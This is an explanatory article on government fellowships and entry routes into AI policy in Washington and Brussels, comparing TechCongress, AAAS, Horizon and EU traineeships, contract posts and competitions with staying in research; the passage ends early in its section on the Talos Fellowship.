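# Government fellowships in Washington and Brussels as a route into AI policy

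## Why advisers recommend government experience, and the case for research

A government fellowship is a funded, fixed-term post in a public office for someone from outside politics. In AI policy, fellows are often engineers, scientists or recent graduates, and they work in offices ranging from a single legislator's staff to the departments that control exports of computer chips. Career advisers recommend these posts to people who want to shape how governments respond to AI. The usual alternative is to stay in research at a university, think tank or AI company and influence officials from outside.

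### Who makes AI policy, and where fellows fit in

In the United States, Congress writes the laws and sets a federal budget of roughly $6 trillion a year. It rarely passes stand-alone bills, so most proposals have to be attached to one that must pass, such as the yearly defence authorisation. The executive branch (the White House, the departments and the agencies) carries out the laws. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide from a career-advice non-profit, about 2,000 White House staff oversee an executive branch of about three million people. Offices below the White House settle much of the detail that matters for AI. Within the Commerce Department, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what AI models can do.

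Staff in a member of Congress's personal office work across all the issues that member handles. Congressional committee staff specialise in their committee's subjects and do much of the drafting of bills. In the executive branch, the administration in power chooses political appointees, who usually leave when it does. Civil servants are career officials who stay in post when the administration changes.

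In Brussels, the European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt them. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the others. The advisers discussed here write almost entirely about Washington.

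People use the word "fellowship" for both placements and research programmes. A placement fellowship puts a person to work in a host office, which is a government office or, in some programmes, a think tank. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, for example, sends early-career technologists to Congress. The Horizon Fellowship, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises to students, also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks. In a research fellowship, the fellow carries out a research project and does not work for government. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. From June to August 2026, each fellow pursued a project on AI governance under an expert supervisor and, despite the programme's Washington label,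 answered to the institute.

### What the advisers recommend

Helen Toner helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, in 2019. That July, she said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that CSET had noticed "a real difference" in approach and background knowledge between people who had worked in a government agency and people who had not (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). Someone who understands how the State Department reaches decisions can suggest a specific change that it might actually make, while outsiders tend to make vague recommendations. When Wiblin asked whether almost any government job would help, even one far from technology, Toner thought that was basically right, but she advised checking with someone who knew the field, because some jobs make certain later moves harder.

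She recommended TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) to people with a technical background, especially those with a doctorate. She also noted that she had not worked in the US government. Her remark about the "real difference" is therefore the impression of an employer at an organisation about six months old. It cannot show whether the difference comes from what agencies teach people or from the kind of people they hire.

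When 80,000 Hours published a second interview with Toner in November 2025, she was CSET's interim executive director and her emphasis had changed. She called it "a bit overrated" for computer scientists to add policy knowledge to their technical training. She wanted economists, historians, accountants and teachers who knew enough mathematics and programming to have experimented with AI models themselves. She mentioned government experience only in passing, and as a mild preference. CSET was about to advertise a research post, and at the senior level it might ask for "maybe some government experience" on top of a graduate degree and years of research. The two interviews are still fairly consistent, since in both she values people who combine some grasp of the technology with knowledge of another field, such as government.

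The fullest recent statement of the case is 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review that the organisation labels a medium-depth investigation. It argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, and that the people who get the details right, bring agencies to agreement and draft language that holds up work inside government. The review opens with the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegal fentanyl drove the increase. The example shows well how a law can fall behind the problem it addresses, but it is weaker support for the point about implementation, since even perfect execution of a law on prescriptions would have missed most of the fentanyl trade. 80,000 Hours also gives no estimate of how often implementation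 is the bigger bottleneck.

The review ranks fellowships among the best entry routes because they offer first-hand experience, funding, training, mentoring and a network. It advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time, though people who already have a strong record elsewhere are an exception. In Congress, a common path is to move from a member's personal office to a committee. The November 2025 guide adds that agencies hire slowly and by idiosyncratic criteria, and that a fellowship can bypass many of these hurdles.

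This advice rests on the idea of career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs easier to get and do well. 80,000 Hours tells beginners to put building it ahead of working on AI. An intern in Congress will probably spend much of the day answering phones, but may learn things and meet people they wouldn't in a job more relevant to AI.

80,000 Hours refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers for practical detail, and recommends it particularly to people working out where they might fit. The free website profiles Congress, agencies and think tanks, and has guides to networking, state-level work and the options for foreign nationals. A placement can show people more directly where they fit. Many programmes exist to bring in people without policy experience, and a fixed term lets a mid-career engineer try the work without giving up a profession.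 But someone who has a miserable year in a congressional office may still fit well in a think tank or an agency. Congress suits people who like speed, politics and a broad portfolio, while think tanks require patience with long projects and agencies require technical skill and a tolerance for bureaucracy.

### The advisers' interests

These recommendations are less independent than they look. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs both Emerging Tech Policy Careers and the Horizon Fellowship, so it both explains the routes into policy and recruits for one of them. At the start of the 2019 interview, Wiblin disclosed that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. That donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had given $55 million to set up CSET, the foundation's largest grant at the time, and Toner had previously worked at the foundation. Open Philanthropy also ran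 its own technology policy fellowship in 2022.

In the 2025 interview, Toner said that CSET still had a lot of funding from the foundation and that no funder was allowed to influence its findings. She also described training people who could take on government roles as one of CSET's two main goals, so CSET has a further stake in careers that lead from a think tank into an agency.

Agreement among these advisers should not count as several independent confirmations. They all argue from experience and conversations with insiders, and none compares people who took a government post with similar people who stayed in research. The advice may still be right, and 80,000 Hours itself publishes much of the case against it.

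### The case for staying in research

Research can also influence policy from outside government, and Toner's think tank, CSET, is a good example. In 2019 it studied what AI progress depends on and singled out the equipment for making advanced chips. One company in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the design software comes mainly from American firms. China could not easily buy substitutes, so export controls on these products could slow its efforts to build its own supply chain. The controls followed, and 80,000 Hours' interviewer counted CSET among the groups whose analysis had led to them.

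The way those controls were carried out supports the case for government experience. Toner thinks officials have not implemented them particularly well or rigorously. Attention shifted to the chips themselves, and colleagues of hers question many of the licences that the government has granted for the equipment. Researchers came up with the idea and the problems arose later, in an agency, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours would predict. CSET also had government experience of its own. Its first executive director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, which funds new technology for the US intelligence agencies, and Toner cites his understanding of Washington as one reason the think tank was able to get started.

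Researchers who move into government give up much of their control over what they work on. Miles Brundage (2024), who then managed a policy research team at OpenAI and had worked at the US Department of Energy and in academia, writes that people in government or industry generally have less autonomy than academics and find it harder to publish. Their employer wants help with its own decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) warns that people working towards senior posts will probably spend most of their time on matters unrelated to AI.

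One reply is that the skills carry over, because drafting policy in one field teaches a person how to do it in another. Brundage offers a better reply based on timing. Many AI policy papers reach him either too early to guide any particular decision or too late to affect it, and people with inside access can more easily see when a decision is coming. Policy researchers are also less free to choose their topics than the contrast implies. Toner said in 2019 that CSET chose many of its topics because of conversations with officials.

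Party politics is a harder drawback to avoid. Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that past associations, including donations, effectively lock a person into one party for many roles. They can also rule out appointed posts while the other party holds the presidency. Civil servants avoid this problem, and many people wait out a hostile administration at a contractor or research organisation such as RAND. Some think tanks are partisan too, so moving into research only partly avoids the problem. Someone unwilling to pick a side has much more reason to avoid Congress and political appointments than agency work.

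Burnout is common, and 80,000 Hours lists it as a separate risk. Hours are long, jobs are insecure, and high turnover means people have to keep building relationships with new colleagues and bosses. 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone who finds Washington's culture of networking and status draining consider research or technical governance instead. A fellowship has an end date, which limits the harm if someone misjudges whether the work suits them.

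80,000 Hours also rates the risk of inadvertent harm as higher in government than in most other AI governance careers, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. A staffer might tie AI safety to one political camp, help create the impression that someone is managing the risks, or hold back a technology that would have done a lot of good. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions with a large possible downside, build expertise first and choose projects that match their abilities. Officials who spoke to 80,000 Hours for the 2019 article were more encouraging, though it could not check their accounts. They thought they had done good mostly by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm, and only rarely by making something remarkable happen.

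Toner similarly expects influence to be modest. She told Wiblin and Harris that grand plans with many steps make little sense in government, but that people who bring slightly different considerations can make small adjustments. She added that someone who bets on being present at a big moment will most likely look back and feel they didn't accomplish much.

The objection that has gained the most weight since 2019 is that reaching a position of influence in government takes time. 80,000 Hours wrote that year that it can take longer than in other fields. It wanted at least 20 senior people with a background in advanced AI and guessed that a typical entrant had a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, so it set a target of 200 entrants. In the same article, it wrote that the median person in AI policy will have little social impact, and it based its recommendation on the rare large successes.

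Slow, uncertain career advancement looks worse if the important decisions will be made soon. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed this with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi on 7 May 2026. Forecasters whose record he respected gave about a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research during 2026. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic had put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%.

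80,000 Hours takes this as a reason to use fellowships. For readers who expect the key decisions within three to five years, its November 2025 guide suggests programmes such as Horizon or TechCongress, congressional staff jobs, and a short master's degree in place of a doctorate or law degree. Todd said that people without an AI background can get into policy roles within a couple of months. New staff have little say at first, so the argument also depends on the claim that busy politicians defer to their staff, so that even fairly junior people can matter. That claim is plausible, and Toner's picture of overworked officials supports it, but it has the least evidence of any step in the argument. Short timelines are also a problem for research, since a doctorate begun in 2026 may end after the decisions it was meant to inform.

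### Research first, government first, or both

Todd sketches three timelines, from a couple of years to a few decades, and argues that people need not all bet on the shortest, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. The same reasoning helps in deciding the order of career moves. The people who gain most from a placement now are those who have expertise an office lacks and mainly need to learn how government works, such as a machine learning engineer with five years' experience.

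Starting in research makes more sense for people who do not yet have anything particular to offer. 80,000 Hours said that rising through academia or a think tank and then getting a political appointment could be a shortcut past the government career ladder, though an extremely competitive one. Getting into research is competitive too. GovAI's *Head of US Policy* job notice reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for its fellowship programme and more than 100 participants, or about one place for every 200 applications. Many foreigners have to start in research because most federal jobs require citizenship, while many think tanks are open to non-citizens. Toner, an Australian, told Wiblin in 2019 that she would need to become a citizen before she could get the security clearances relevant to her.

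Brundage does not rank government above research, and he has worked in both. He sees government and industry as places for people who want to be near new developments and daily decisions, and academia and civil society as places for people who want to study and criticise those decisions with some claim to impartiality. He encourages most people to try several sectors and to do in each what the others make impossible. However, someone who cares a great deal about freedom to publish may do best to spend a whole career in academia.

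He wrote this in April 2024 and warns that his own jobs have probably biased him. He had the impression, which he calls anecdotal, that the job market had too few senior AI policy researchers who could work alone and supervise others, and too many junior applicants who needed supervision. He thought government hiring might create new junior posts. If that still holds, a young researcher waiting for a think tank job has a reason to apply for a government placement, largely regardless of whether implementation matters more than ideas.

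## How the Washington fellowships work

TechCongress, AAAS and Horizon all select people with technical expertise, teach them how Washington works and help them find a host office, which then directs their work. They differ in whom they accept, what they pay and when fellows find an office. Their main programmes all involve a long wait between applying and starting. Someone who met the TechCongress deadline in June 2026 will begin in January 2027, and someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 will probably not start full-time work until summer 2027. This delay is a real drawback for anyone who expects the important decisions on AI to be made within a few years.

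### TechCongress

TechCongress sends its Congressional Innovation Fellows only to Congress. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* sets out two tracks for the January 2027 cohort. Early-career applicants need two to six years of experience after a first degree, and mid-career applicants, whom the programme calls senior fellows, need at least eight. Graduate study counts towards the total but internships do not, so people can apply straight after a doctorate but not straight after a bachelor's degree.

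TechCongress applicants do not need a computer science degree. Aleena Khan, who manages the programme's outreach, recalls in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that it first looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering. It has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists, because technology policy has spread into fields such as housing and health care.

TechCongress has tightened its citizenship rule. An earlier call, recorded in After School Africa's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, was open to anyone legally authorised to work in the United States. Applicants must now be US citizens or eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which protects some people from deportation if they came to the country as children.

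Applicants to TechCongress write two essays and a technology policy memo, and submit a résumé without their name or photograph. First-round reviewers read this material without knowing who wrote it. Applicants who pass this round have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and TechCongress checks references before making offers. The process takes eight to ten weeks. TechCongress allows applicants to use AI tools, though Khan warns that reviewers notice when a language model has written the personal answers.

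TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks in orientation. They attend workshops on legislative procedure, committee jurisdiction, memo writing and investigations, then visit universities, advocacy groups and technology companies. They spend roughly the next three weeks looking for a congressional office to work in. TechCongress arranges meetings with congressional staff, but the fellows do most of the searching. TechCongress says every fellow so far has found a placement. It pays the stipend, so an office risks little by accepting a fellow, which helps explain this record.

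The 2027 stipends are $78,000 a year for early-career fellows and $100,600 for mid-career fellows, according to the America's Future job listing *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026). Early-career fellows serve only from January to October, so they receive about $65,000. Both groups also get $500 for professional clothes and help with health insurance, travel and moving costs.

Fellows report to a senior staff member, such as a legislative director. They read bills, meet outside groups, advise colleagues, help organise hearings and write oversight letters, which press an agency or company for information. They advise on technology policy rather than build software for the office. TechCongress acknowledges that fellows rarely get legislation passed during their term, and it judges success more by what they learn and whether they work out what to do next. Khan calls the fellowship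 "a master's in Congress".

The work also covers more than AI. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, ten in personal offices and five with committees. Nine have AI in their portfolios, always alongside other subjects. Elizabeth Merrigan, for example, covers AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz along with online safety, data privacy and the modernisation of the Senate. Alexander Koch has a narrower brief on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, covering export controls and semiconductors.

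The TechCongress fellowship does not come with a job at the end, so fellows who want to stay in Congress have to find a post there. Halfway through the term, TechCongress brings the cohort together to discuss the job search, and it later pays for sessions with a career coach. Mid-career fellows can extend their stipend by a month and early-career fellows by two weeks.

TechCongress has also placed people in the executive branch, but only through its *AI Security Fellowship*, which it described as a one-time stopgap. The fellowship offered experienced technologists a year in a federal agency, starting in August or September 2024, to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The work included risk assessments and advice on testing models, and the stipend was $190,000. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than halfway through the planned year.

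### AAAS

The AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) are much older and larger, and most fellows do not work on AI. The programme began in 1973 with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*. It now has legislative and executive tracks, plus a small judicial track at the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges.

AAAS applicants must be US citizens with a doctorate or, in engineering, a master's degree and three years of professional experience. A software engineer with a bachelor's degree and ten years at an AI company could apply to TechCongress but not to AAAS. AAAS applications open in June in some years and in September in others, and the fellowship starts the following September. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced a September opening for 2026–27 applications.

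About 30 scientific societies are partners, and many of them sponsor fellows in Congress under their own rules and pay rates. The American Physical Society, for example, required its 2026–27 applicants to be members and to hold either a doctorate in physics or a related field, or a master's degree with three years of relevant work. It offered $88,992, according to University of Illinois' *Now Open*. The American Institute of Physics pays $91,000. Stipends in the main programme range from $99,000 to $129,000, according to the grants directory Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*. A physicist who wants to work in Congress may therefore be eligible for more than one fellowship, at different salaries.

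AAAS interviews its finalists in the spring. All fellows then attend a two-week orientation in Washington in September. Congressional fellows look for an office after the orientation, much as TechCongress fellows do. Executive branch fellows need a host earlier, because some agencies must clear them before they can start.

Fellows have 45 days after starting to negotiate a written plan for the year with their host office, according to AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff*. They attend workshops on policy, communication and leadership, a careers conference midway through the year, and a summit at the end. Program staff try to visit each first-year fellow at work. The initial term is 12 months, and some fellows stay for a second year.

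People who want to work on AI in Congress can apply to AAAS's Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, formerly called the Rapid Response Cohort in AI. Six of the 38 fellows whom AAAS assigned to Congress for 2025–26 belonged to it, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026).

The whole programme shrank by 47% that year, from 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class to 148 in the 2025–26 class. The true fall may be somewhat smaller, because the 148 may be an early count, and AAAS warns that class size fluctuates in the first months while fellows wait for security clearances.

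Federal cuts are the obvious explanation for the fall, though the evidence is circumstantial. Science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a study by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on the federal workforce, reported in Government Executive (2026). AAAS counts host agencies among the programme's funders, and an agency that is losing staff has less money and supervision to offer a fellow. AAAS does not divide the 281 by branch of government, so it is unclear how much of the fall happened in agencies.

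The executive track has survived, taking 102 of the 148 fellows in 2025–26. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists 15 departments and agencies for 2026–27, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The list does not give the number of fellows at each one, so readers cannot tell from it whether placements have recovered. AAAS's new Pathways to Policy Fellowship places scientists outside the government, in non-profits, think tanks and companies. Its 2025–26 pilot had six members.

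### Horizon

The Horizon Fellowship is nearly a continuation of the *Technology Policy Fellowship* that the foundation Open Philanthropy used to run. The earlier programme offered the same choice of Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. All 15 finalists in its first round found placements. In the next round, most fellows were to train part-time for ten weeks in early 2023 and then have two months to find a host. Horizon has kept that timetable but dropped a separate arrangement for congressional fellows, who moved to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organisation.

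Horizon offers fellowships at three levels for 2027. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate. Fellows have at least three years of experience or a doctorate. The senior level is new and is for people with 12 or more years of experience who have held leadership roles. Horizon looks for expertise in a technology, which applicants can show through jobs, research, coursework or serious self-study. It does not require previous policy work or a particular degree.

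Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a recent graduate will not get experience inside government from a first Horizon placement, although the programme counts as a route into public service. Older fellows have more choice. A Horizon representative explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* that a fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or an agency, or the other way round.

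Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and complete a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Horizon planned to make most offers for 2027 by the end of November 2026. Training covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. It runs remotely from January to March and ends with a weekend in Washington. People can keep their jobs or finish a degree during training.

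Fellows then spend April and May looking for a host. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice. Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a job board's copy of the call for the previous cohort, gave a placement rate of 100%, and Binghamton University's 2027 notice gives "nearly 100%". Both figures cover only people Horizon had already selected, so they don't measure an applicant's chance of getting a post.

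Horizon starts paying fellows when the placement begins. The 2027 salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows (up from $75,000 in 2026), $130,000 for fellows (up from $113,000) and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, with another $17,000 towards benefits. Horizon now pays someone with three years of experience $29,400 more than TechCongress pays someone with eight, and both could work in the same congressional office.

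The host decides what a fellow does each day. Fellows in an agency are likely to do research, draft policy documents, brief senior officials and seek agreement from other agencies. Fellows in Congress do much the same work as TechCongress fellows. Junior fellows at think tanks mostly help with other people's research, write short pieces and organise events, while more experienced fellows may lead projects. Placements last six months for junior fellows and 12 months for the others, with a possible second term.

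In 2026 Horizon opened a faster route, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who can work on AI security in the executive branch with little preparation (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Applications closed on 22 July, and placements were to start as soon as possible. Pay begins at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows. The programme suits people who already have relevant experience, ideally with a security clearance, so it is of little use to newcomers who want a quick way in.

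### The Presidential Management Fellows programme

The federal government also had its own fellowship for people with advanced degrees, the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) Program. Fellows worked in an agency for two years and could then move into a permanent civil service job, which none of the programmes above offers directly. Some agencies could appoint non-citizens, but the PMF rules allowed those fellows to become permanent employees only if they had become US citizens or nationals by the end of the two years.

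President Trump ordered an end to the programme in February 2025. 80,000 Hours still named it as an option in 2026, but it is unclear whether any part has survived. Applicants can't count on it unless the Office of Personnel Management, which ran it, opens a new round.

### What limits access

Foreign nationals have few options. AAAS and Horizon's rapid response programme require US citizenship, and TechCongress does too, with an exception only for people eligible for DACA. The main Horizon Fellowship requires eligibility to work in the United States, according to Rutgers University. But non-citizens may be unable to take placements that need a security clearance, as Open Philanthropy warned applicants to the earlier programme.

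Clearances can also delay citizens. Some AAAS fellows need one before their assignment and stipend can begin, which is awkward for someone who has already resigned. TechCongress does not require a clearance, but it warns that committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take a fellow without one.

Fellows have to live in or near Washington, with rare exceptions in the rapid response programme. Horizon offers up to $3,000 for the move. TechCongress offers up to $2,000, plus up to $2,000 for the first month's accommodation. For someone with a family or a lease, the timing of the placement matters more than these sums. Horizon fellows can find a host before they move, whereas TechCongress fellows arrive in January without knowing where they will work.

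Party control affects where fellows can go and what they can do there. Almost every TechCongress fellow has to work for one party, because a personal office belongs to a member of one party and the two parties hire separate staff on most committees. For its 2026 cohort, TechCongress planned to recruit up to 20 people and divide them equally between Democratic and Republican offices. It placed 15, of whom eight went to Democrats and six to Republicans. The other works for the House Appropriations Committee on its procedures.

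The shortage of AI specialists in Congress gives fellows an opening. In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was looking for a fellow to work only on AI in his personal office. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI. Moran said other offices have someone who handles AI, but "it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". TechCongress fellows are not exceptions, since an outside programme pays them and they also cover other subjects.

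Personal offices get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, who brief the members of their committee. Moran has less access to this knowledge than some colleagues because he does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation. He does sit on the China Select Committee, which has technology staff but cannot send bills to the House floor. Having his own fellow partly makes up for this disadvantage.

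The majority party hires most committee staff. After the November election, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take over the House majority in January 2027. Democrats will then choose most of the House's committee experts on AI, and Republicans will have fewer committee posts to fill. The 2027 TechCongress fellows will be looking for offices in late January and February, probably while committees are still hiring. That should help fellows who want to work for Democrats on a committee. Personal offices such as Moran's will matter more for those who would rather work for Republicans.

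The table shows 2027 terms for TechCongress and Horizon and 2026–27 terms for AAAS, though the AAAS range of $99,000 to $129,000 comes from an undated listing.

| Programme | Eligibility | Initial length | Annual rate of pay | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, early-career | US citizen or DACA-eligible; 2–6 years' experience | 10 months | $78,000 | Congress |
| TechCongress, mid-career | US citizen or DACA-eligible; 8+ years' experience | 12 months | $100,600 | Congress |
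| AAAS | US citizen; doctorate, or engineering master's and 3 years' experience | 12 months | $99,000–$129,000; partner societies set their own rates | Congress, agencies, Federal Judicial Center; some non-government hosts |
| Horizon, junior fellow | US work authorisation; usually under 3 years' experience, no doctorate | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Horizon, fellow | US work authorisation; usually 3+ years' experience or a doctorate | 12 months | $130,000 | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
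| Horizon, senior fellow | US work authorisation; usually 12+ years' experience | 12 months | $190,000+ | Congress, agencies, think tanks |

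## How people enter the EU institutions

In Washington, outside organisations pay fellows and help them find a government office to work in. The EU institutions mostly recruit people themselves, through paid traineeships, fixed-term contracts and competitions for permanent jobs. Outside programmes such as the Talos Fellowship supplement these routes by training people for this work and mostly placing them in think tanks.

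The Commission, which includes the AI Office, has about 32,000 staff and offers newcomers more openings than the Parliament or the Council.

### Traineeships

The Commission's Blue Book traineeship is a five-month post in one of its departments. According to the European Commission (2026), about 1,000 trainees start each March and another 1,000 each October, and they are paid about €1,538 a month. Most places go to EU citizens, though some departments take a few people from elsewhere.

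University graduates applying for the Commission's Blue Book traineeship need a degree of at least three years and advanced (C1) English, French or German, according to CDE Almería's *Programa de prácticas Blue Book*. Applications for traineeships starting in March 2027 closed on 4 September 2026, about six months before the start. The Commission planned to pre-select candidates in September and October and make its final choices in November and December, according to EfVET's *European Commission opens Blue Book traineeships to VET graduates*.

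Most trainees have to leave when the five months are up. In the discussion below their 2026 forum post, *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, current and former Commission staff guess that 10–20% of trainees get to stay on, or 100 to 200 people from each intake. (EAs are effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good.) The writers also guess, with low confidence, that more than 70% of Commission staff under 30 started as Blue Book trainees. Both guesses could be right, since most young staff could have started as trainees even if few trainees get to stay.

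The Parliament's equivalent is the Schuman traineeship, which also lasts five months. Twice a year the Parliament takes about 500 trainees in fields that include law and IT, according to the European Parliament's *Schuman traineeship* (2026). Applications for March 2027 closed on 31 October 2026, and applicants for an October start apply in May. Trainees earn about €1,500 a month, according to *Schuman Traineeship at the European Parliament*, a listing from Scholarships for Africans. Some trainees work in the Parliament's research service, which writes independent analysis for members and committees. The research service is probably the best placement for someone who knows AI and wants to learn how legislators use evidence.

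Few people can do both the Parliament traineeship and the Commission's Blue Book traineeship. The Parliament rejects anyone who has already worked or trained in an EU institution for more than two months, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). Before the European Commission revised its traineeship rules in July 2026, its *Legal base* set the Blue Book limit at six weeks and counted work for a member of the Parliament towards it. Anyone hoping to use a short job in one institution as a step towards a traineeship in another should check the current limit first.

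### Parliamentary assistants and national experts

Members of the European Parliament choose their own assistants, so candidates apply directly to a member's office, much as they would to a personal office in Congress. The job depends on that member keeping their seat. Assistants help with amendments, briefings and negotiations between political groups. According to the forum post by Commission staff, political roles like this one, or a job with a political group, usually offer the most influence in the Parliament. However, the work is partisan, and assistants may do very little on AI if their member has no part in AI legislation.

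Secondment is for people who already work for a public administration, usually a national one. The home employer lends an official to the Commission for a fixed period and normally keeps paying the salary. A newcomer would first need a job in a national ministry or regulator. That job may be worth having anyway, because national officials do much of the Council's negotiating and national authorities enforce most of the AI Act. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* says that working for the Council largely means working in the civil service or politics of a member state.

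### Contract posts at the AI Office

The AI Office offers the most direct route for people with technical skills. It expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows, through its latest call, which closed on 8 September 2026. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to apply. The new posts would bring the Office to about 165 staff, according to the trade publication Forkast.

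Technology specialists build and run tests of what general-purpose models can do and what risks they pose. They also investigate possible breaches of the AI Act and deal with AI companies and national authorities. The Commission wanted people with experience in areas such as model evaluation, interpretability, cybersecurity and computing hardware. It set no minimum years of experience for these specialists, whereas a legal officer with a master's degree needed at least two years of relevant work.

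Applicants to the AI Office had to be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They filled in the Office's form and also registered with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which runs recruitment for the EU institutions. When a post becomes vacant, the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches. It may then invite those people to an interview, EPSO's multiple-choice tests for contract staff, or both. Candidates must pass the tests before they can start work, but passing does not guarantee a job.

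The first contract lasts one year, and the Office can extend it to six years in total. The limit is a serious drawback for a regulator that needs experienced specialists. Someone who joins in 2027 will have to leave by 2033 unless they find another kind of post, such as a permanent one.

The European AI Office has been slow to recruit technical staff. Its first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The AI Office is hiring*), and the Commission was still recruiting from that call in December 2024 (European Commission, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*, 2024). Either a lack of good candidates or a slow hiring procedure could explain the delay.

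Pay may also put some engineers off. Contract staff in the grade that covers technology specialists earn €4,449 to €5,034 a month, or about €53,000 to €60,000 a year, according to EU Jobs' *Contract staff*. That is far below the $130,000 that Horizon pays a fellow with three years' experience, although EU staff can also receive allowances.

### Competitions for permanent posts

Most Commission staff are permanent officials who passed an EPSO competition. Candidates who pass go on a reserve list from which the institutions may recruit. The main graduate competition is for AD 5, the entry grade for administrators, who mostly do policy work. Applicants need a three-year degree in any subject and two EU languages, but no work experience. Basic pay starts at €6,153 a month plus allowances, according to *Vorbereitungstipps fuer das AD5 Auswahlverfahren* (2026), a set of slides on the Austrian government's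 job site, jobboerse.gv.at.

The latest AD 5 competition, the first for generalists since 2019, closed on 10 March 2026. It consists of multiple-choice tests of reasoning, EU knowledge and digital skills, followed by an essay (EPSO, 2026). Verbal reasoning makes up 35% of the final score, EU knowledge and digital skills 25% each, and the essay 15%. The numerical and abstract reasoning tests are pass/fail and don't count towards the final score. A machine learning engineer therefore gets little credit for mathematical ability and none for knowing how AI models work.

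The competition offered 1,490 places, about ten times as many as in 2019. In February, Euronews' *EPSO exam* (2026) reported that between 50,000 and 60,000 people would probably apply, which would have given each applicant about a 3% chance of a place. According to EPSO's recruitment site, EU Careers, 174,727 people actually applied. That is one place for every 117 applicants, compared with roughly one for every 154 in 2019, so the rise in applications cancelled nearly all the benefit of the longer list. The Commission staff estimate in their forum post that only about a third of the people on the new list will get a job from it. If they are right, about one applicant in 350 will become an official this way.

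The number of applicants has also slowed the competition. EPSO split the tests into two rounds, scheduling the reasoning tests for 9–13 November 2026 and the rest for 2027. People who applied in March 2026 will therefore wait well over a year for a result.

People from under-represented countries have to pass the same tests as other applicants, but they may find it easier to get from the reserve list to a job. Italians made up 45.4% of applicants, while the Commission considers 15 of the 27 nationalities under-represented on its staff. A 2025 decision allows it to take measures to correct such gaps, according to EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026). Graduates in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries have largely stayed away, and Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026) points to their stronger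 job markets at home.

Specialist competitions suit experienced technical staff better. One for grade AD 7, which closed in June 2026, offered 184 places in data science and accepted degrees in AI. Candidates with a relevant master's degree also needed at least five years of relevant work after completing it, according to EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026). Another, for grade AD 8, had an AI field and took applications until 13 October 2026, according to EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)*.

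### The Talos Fellowship

The Talos Fellowship is the nearest European counterpart to Horizon. It began as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, run by Training for Good, which has since become the Talos Network. In 2024 the fellowship lasted seven months and had two tracks. Everyone took an eight-week course and spent a week in Brussels, and fellows on the placement track then worked at a think tank for four to six months on €2,000 a month, according to *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*.

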